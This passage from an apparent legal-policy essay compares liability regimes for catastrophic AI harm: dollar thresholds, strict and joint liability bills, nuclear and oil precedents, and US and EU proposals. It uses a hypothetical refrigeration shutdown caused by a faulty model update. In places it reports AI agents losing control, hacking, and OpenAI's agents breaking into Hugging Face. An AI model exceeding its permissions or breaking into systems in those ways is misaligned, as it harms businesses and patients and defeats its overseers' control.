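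Suppose a developer replaces the model behind its API. Over the next three weeks, the new version shuts down warehouses one by one, whenever electricity prices rise in their area. A court looking for a common cause would find one incident, the faulty update. A court following the New York cases could find 400 incidents, and on that approach an accident spread over many customers would almost never reach $1 billion. If the developer learned of the problem in the first week and left the update in place, a court could also treat that decision as a new cause and count the later shutdowns separately.

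Developers could argue for the narrower count because the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from a draft of SB 53. A regulator would answer that one faulty update is a single incident even without those words. I expect that answer to succeed for an update, but not for unrelated customers who misuse the same model. If scammers used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 50,000 people, the losses would reach $1 billion without any single incident being large.

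The ARCH Act's twelve-month total would include the scams without anyone having to count incidents. But it would also add together unrelated accidents, and its cutoff is arbitrary. A $600 million loss in March and a $500 million loss in April of the following year would not count together, but they would if the second loss came a month earlier. Someone injured in the first accident might wait most of a year to learn whether the developer was strictly liable, and it is hard to see why that person's rights should depend on later harm to other people.

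### How older laws count

Several older statutes also depend on a total, and they have avoided some of these problems.

| Law | What it adds up | Who decides | What crossing the line does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism insurance law (2002) | Insured property and casualty losses: more than $5 million for one act, and more than $200 million in a calendar year | Treasury Secretary certifies the act | The government shares insurers' losses |
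| US nuclear liability law: "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" | Harm outside the plant, with several alternative tests, including $5 million of damage in total | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operators lose defences, including absence of fault |
| US nuclear liability law: overall limit | Liability from one nuclear incident, a little over $16 billion | Federal court | Liability stops growing |
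| US Oil Pollution Act | Damages from one offshore spill: $75 million in 1990, now about $168 million | Courts and the federal oil spill fund | The leaseholder's damages stop growing, unless it loses the limit |
| EU product liability directive of 1985 | Deaths and injuries from "identical items with the same defect"; countries could set a cap of at least 70 million ECU, the euro's predecessor | National courts | The producer's liability stops growing |

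Most of these statutes either limit how much someone owes or determine who shares a loss. None eliminates a company's liability because the accident was too large. Caps leave victims of large accidents with less compensation, but a company never benefits under them from making an accident larger.

The terrorism law is useful mainly because it counts insured losses, which insurers already record, so the Treasury can add up existing figures. The certification is final, and no court can review it. But the procedure has been tested little. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the original law set no deadline for a decision, so policyholders could not be sure how to classify their claims. Counting insured losses would work poorly for AI at present because many insurers exclude AI harm, so an accident could ruin hundreds of companies and still produce a small insured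 total.

The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, is the closest precedent for the ARCH Act, because victims can win more easily if an accident is declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes that decision once for all claims, so juries don't each have to calculate the total damage, and courts cannot review it. The commission also has several tests for substantial harm, such as the death or hospitalisation of five people within 30 days, so it doesn't need a precise total for the whole accident. In April 1980, it decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify, because too little radiation had left the site. The decision took about a year, which is slow but much faster than litigating the total in hundreds of separate cases.

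Separate trials would be unfair as well as slow. Suppose a food company with $2 million of spoiled stock sues under the ARCH Act. It must prove $998 million of other people's losses, using records it doesn't have. If it fails, the next claimant can try again, because a judgment generally doesn't bind people who took no part in the case. If it succeeds, many courts would let later claimants rely on the finding against the developer, so the developer would have to win the same argument in every case.

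The Oil Pollution Act defines an incident as an occurrence or "series of occurrences having the same origin". Under that definition, 400 shutdowns caused by one faulty update would be one incident, even if they happened over three weeks.

The old European directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries per defect instead of per event, an approach that also suits software. Germany set its cap at €85 million and reduced every victim's compensation proportionally if claims exceeded it. But identical items can keep injuring people for years, so nobody can know the final total until the last claim arrives. A person hurt by a common defect could also receive less than someone with the same injury from a rare one. The revised directive does not allow such caps.

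### Drafting that would mend the thresholds

The planning duties need the least change. A forecast should include every loss that the accident would cause, even one that no victim could recover, because the purpose is to prevent harm. A threshold of "more than $1 billion in economic loss" would therefore suit SB 53 better than one based on property damage. It would also cover the refrigeration accident without an argument about whether a contract is property. Legislators could adjust the threshold for inflation, as SB 1047 would have done. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion will buy only what about $744 million buys today, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller accidents.

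The reporting duty shouldn't depend on whether damage reaches $1 billion. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report, which is usually enough time to establish that it lost control of an agent and that the agent did serious damage. The law could require a report whenever a loss of control has caused, or could reasonably cause, $10 million of damage, and let the developer correct the estimate later. A false alarm would be a small burden, since the developer would only have to write a short report.

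For strict liability, the better fix is to remove the dollar threshold. If training a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, as the ARCH Act declares, it is dangerous whether or not losses reach $1 billion. A list of dangerous conduct would be more reliable than a threshold at keeping everyday mistakes, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, out of a regime meant for disasters, because a court can establish what a model did long before it can add up everyone's losses. If legislators still want a threshold, one agency should determine the total for all claims, using the oil law's definition of an incident, and the time limit for suing should run from that decision.

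Defining aggregate harm more accurately would not fix an immunity that begins at a dollar threshold, because the developer would still pay less for an accident that crossed it. Legislators who want to protect developers that follow their safety protocols could cap those developers' liability instead. With a $200 million cap, the refrigeration developer would still pay its $160 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability it would pay $200 million instead of $480 million, and the victims would receive $360 million instead of $640 million. This is a large loss for the victims, but they would know what they were losing, and a larger accident would never reduce what the developer pays.

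All of these counts depend on knowing which model caused the damage. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harm from their models could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to them. The three enacted laws contain no such duty, so a regulator adding up the losses from a faulty update may have to rely on whatever logs the companies chose to keep.

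## Proposals that fix in advance who pays

Under ordinary tort law, nobody knows who will pay for an accident like the refrigeration shutdown until a jury has set the percentages and the weaker companies have run out of money. Several proposals would settle much of this in advance by statute, but they differ on who should bear the loss.

### Making developers pay

The ARCH Act, one of two model bills the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, makes developers strictly and jointly liable. If one developer trained a model and another retrained it, each can owe the victims full damages. Deployers, hosts, users, data suppliers and universities owe nothing under the act unless they share the developer's management.

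The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives reasons for fixing in advance who pays. The losses from a catastrophic AI accident would be too large for a victim, deployer or insurer to absorb, and victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inaccessible in the developer's labs. It also compares frontier AI to blasting, which stays dangerous however careful the company is.

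If enough patients in the refrigeration case suffered serious injuries for the act to apply, the developer would owe $640 million, twice the $320 million the victims would collect under several liability. This assumes the court would still deduct the claimants' 20%, which the act does not address.

The deployer carries twice the developer's share of the blame, yet it would owe nothing under the act. The act partly addresses this by preserving all other claims, so the victims could still sue the deployer for negligence. The developer would find it harder to recover from the deployer, because the act grants contribution only against other developers and voids any contract that makes someone else indemnify a frontier developer. If general contribution law filled the gap, the developer would recover $160 million and bear $480 million. If not, it would bear the whole $640 million and would have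 to control careless customers through higher prices or conditions of access. Unlike a victim, a developer can impose an approval step on every customer at once.

The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller accidents but requires a defect. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer can escape that role by proving that someone else's change to the model, which the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as such a change. Developers, distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable, and "deployer" includes anyone who uses the model, so the warehouse company could owe the whole loss too.

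Both bills tell courts what to weigh when the payers settle up among themselves.

| Factor | ARCH Act | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the model's abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution to the configuration in which it did harm | Yes | Yes |
| Closeness to the harm, in time and function | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution to the defect | No | Yes |
| Access to information about the model's behaviour and risks | No | Yes |

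The ARCH Act's list leaves out carelessness. Two developers whose work contributed equally would pay equally, even if one had tested its version thoroughly and the other had not tested at all. The longer list is closer to how juries weigh fault. In the refrigeration case, access to information would count against the developer, and configuration and closeness would count against the deployer.

Ambiguous wording in the product liability bill could undo its main rule. The bill makes each company jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. If that phrase means "if", the developer can owe $640 million, but if it sets the amount, the developer owes $160 million. The section's title refers to joint and several liability, which supports the first reading, but any developer would argue for the second.

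The bill also requires developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and lets a court assume the worst about any that are missing. This would help with the evidence problems described earlier, but the duty does not cover deployers, who hold the agent's instructions and permission settings.

Under the ARCH Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy. A developer that keeps its model behind an API gets neither the foreseeability limit nor the time limit. If courts treat the open-weights clause as a ceiling on liability, a developer could end its liability by publishing the weights and waiting five years, although nobody can recall the copies.

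### The nuclear comparison

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also fixes the payer in advance. Each operator of a large American nuclear plant has to buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total limit of a little over $16 billion. Victims can sue whomever they like, and the same money covers anyone found liable, including the company that designed the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling. The main international nuclear conventions go further and generally make the operator the only party that victims can sue.

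Channelling liability to plant operators protected reactor manufacturers, which had been unwilling to risk bankruptcy over a single accident. The ARCH Act instead protects the companies that operate the technology and makes its developer liable. Both laws place liability on a small group of rich companies that are easy to identify, but the ARCH Act requires no insurance and creates no shared fund. If the liable developer were a start-up worth $200 million, large damages would still leave victims with an orphan share, the part that no liable party can pay.

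A fund would also be harder to build for AI. Around 95 reactors share the second layer of nuclear cover. If ten frontier developers had to guarantee $15 billion between them, each would have to promise $1.5 billion.

Channelling liability to one party weakens everyone else's incentive to prevent harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes up for this by approving reactor designs before anyone builds them, but no American agency licenses companies that deploy AI agents.

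### Disasters too large to pay for

Even strict liability can't deter a harm that would cost more than everything the developer owns. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil proposed that courts address this by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer also risked a much larger one.

Suppose a practice creates a 1% chance of the $800 million refrigeration loss and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that does $1.1 trillion of damage. The developer could pay at most $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $1 trillion. Multiplied by the 1-in-100,000 chance, that is $10 million of expected harm that the developer would never pay for. A court could instead charge for this expected harm after the smaller accident. Since that accident has a 1% chance of happening, the extra damages would have to be $10 million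 divided by 0.01, or $1 billion.

American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court has also said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional. An extra $1 billion would be only 1.25 times the $800 million loss, but if the odds of the disaster were 1 in 10,000, the extra award would be $10 billion, or 12.5 times the loss. A jury in a case about spoiled insulin has no good way to tell which odds are right. A defender could reply that leaving out the larger risk sets it at zero, which is certainly too low. The proposal would also, oddly, pay the refrigeration victims for a disaster that never happened, though a statute could send the money to a public fund.

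### When a deployer stands in for the developer

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would let people sue the developer of an AI system in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or a dangerous defect. A deployer, which here means anyone who uses or operates the system, would be liable on the same terms only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

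If a deployer did neither, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request, provided the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. Many states already treat shops that sell defective products similarly. This leaves the victim with somebody to sue and gives the deployer a reason to avoid suppliers that could vanish.

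The rule works less well with three companies. Under the bill's definitions, the company that trained the refrigeration model and the company that built the agent are both developers, and the warehouse company is the deployer. The model's developer can pay and the agent's builder can't, but the dismissal rule refers to "the developer" in the singular. If one solvent developer is enough, the warehouse company is dismissed from the case despite its 20% share of the blame, because carelessness is not intentional misuse. If both must be solvent, the warehouse company may be liable for the builder's $320 million share, which is more than five times what it can pay. It could seek indemnity from the builder, but would recover little because the builder has run out of money.

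The bill also says that a developer and a deployer who both contributed may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each caused. Joint and several liability would make each liable for the whole harm, which conflicts with limiting each to its own portion, so a court would have to ignore one part of the phrase.

Two other provisions would change the refrigeration case more clearly. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the shops and clinics could claim lost profits, which ordinary tort law usually doesn't allow. It also makes unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable in contracts between developers and deployers, so courts might not enforce the caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms. States could still pass stronger protections.

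### Protecting users

In *Whodunit?*, a student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Pearson (2026) proposes a "negligence shield" for people who use AI. A user would be liable for what a model did only if the user was at least reckless, meaning that the user had thought of the danger and ignored it. The shield would not protect users who had technical knowledge of AI, whose model had done something similar before, or who chose a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

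Pearson would make the company that brought the model to market bear the loss, even if a different company developed it. Pearson argues that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent harm most easily. Ordinary users can't tell which instructions are risky, so a careful user would have to give up many harmless uses. Developers know more about what goes wrong and can block a narrower range of requests. Pearson also thinks competition and the prospect of profit would keep companies developing AI under stricter liability.

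In the refrigeration case, the deployer would take on the warehouse company's 20%, though it already can't pay its own 40%. Under several liability the victims would receive $260 million instead of $320 million, because they would lose the warehouse company's $60 million. Under joint liability the developer would cover the shortfall and pay $540 million.

Pearson rejects strict product liability as too blunt for AI, a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer. But a company that must pay for its customers' carelessness is in much the same position, since it might be liable however careful it was. The exceptions are also awkward for businesses, because a warehouse company that hired an AI engineer could lose its protection from liability while a rival that hired nobody kept it. Pearson's examples are mostly individuals, such as an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes something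 defamatory that an AI invented, and the case for protecting them is much stronger. Limiting the protection to consumers would remove most of the problem.

In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Pearson also argued against treating AI like a wild animal, saying that a model won't break out of a computer and attack the neighbours, "at least, not yet".

### Shielding developers

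Illinois's SB 3444 would excuse developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, leaving victims to bear much of the largest losses. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), a developer counts as having met the bill's publication requirements if it agrees to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or signs a qualifying agreement with a US federal agency. A developer that sells in Europe must already follow the European requirements, so it might need to do very little extra to get the immunity. The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

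OpenAI backed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company told Wired this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. One can reasonably argue that a company that could lose everything in one accident may hold back useful products, and that immunity rewards it for publishing a safety plan.

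Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil found the bill "pretty indefensible" because it offers near-total protection in return for a weak requirement.

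The immunity protects only developers, so it would also leave other companies in the chain worse off. A hospital group that deployed a model would remain liable for the same disaster. In a state with joint liability, it could owe the developer's share as well, and it generally could not claim contribution from the developer, which was never liable to the victims.

Experts told Munis in April 2026 that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Illinois Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, and on 22 May it went back to the Assignments committee. The state enacted SB 315, a transparency and audit law, two months later.

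### Washington's preference for existing law

Senior officials in the Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law than write new rules. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that President Trump also wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of control. On 9 October his AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

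It remains unsettled whether existing law makes the creators liable. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that there might be nobody liable. Bessent's formula also leaves unclear whether the creator of the refrigeration agent is the company that trained the model or the one that built the agent on top of it.

Other federal proposals differ on developers' liability. A March 2026 draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools. That rule would protect the refrigeration developer from liability whenever an extortionist used its model,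 even if the developer had carelessly left out the safeguard meant to stop him.

Hawley argued at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September that people who make a product recklessly should pay when it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of his Republican colleagues on the panel were more worried about losing ground to China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law was flexible enough to deal with AI agents, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human culprits.

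By 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call describes the bill's test for liability as reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users, while Stanciuc describes it as developers' failure to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference matters because ordinary carelessness is much easier to prove than recklessness.

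Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. It is the federal proposal closest to the Future of Life Institute's view.

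Ramakrishnan's warning that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks applies most strongly to the administration's approach. Suppose a $2 million test would remove the 1% chance of the refrigeration accident. Under joint liability, a developer that was sure to pay would save an expected $4.8 million by running the test. If the developer thinks claimants have only a 30% chance of proving negligence, the expected saving falls to $1.44 million, so it skips the test.

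Ramakrishnan recommends regulating first, which is one remedy. Strict liability also removes much of the problem, because the developer pays regardless of what anyone can prove about its conduct, so the test is again worth $4.8 million. Trahan and the Future of Life Institute therefore answer Ramakrishnan better than Bessent does. Their answer is weakest, and the case for regulation strongest, for disasters whose damages exceed the developer's assets, because the developer can't pay in full even if it is certain to be held liable.

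### A divided European Parliament

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed making the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, with compulsory insurance. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly liable to the victim and would then divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. Control is easier to establish than blame. However, the proposal capped total compensation for deaths and injuries from one operation of a system at €2 million. If the refrigeration shutdown had qualified, the injured patients would have received, in total, about 1% of their $200 million in losses.

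The European Commission's fault-based AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, was milder. In 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and members of the Parliament disagreed about whether to resist. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive and had drafted the 2020 plan, wanted to keep it. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted another committee's opinion, thought it premature to add rules before the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive had taken effect. The law professor Andrea Bertolini also criticised the Commission's text in a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, and recommended strict liability for a single operator of each high-risk system.

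National laws still differ on liability for the food companies' spoiled stock. A French court can, without proof of fault, hold whoever controls a thing liable for the damage it does, while a German court would usually require the food companies to show that somebody had been careless.
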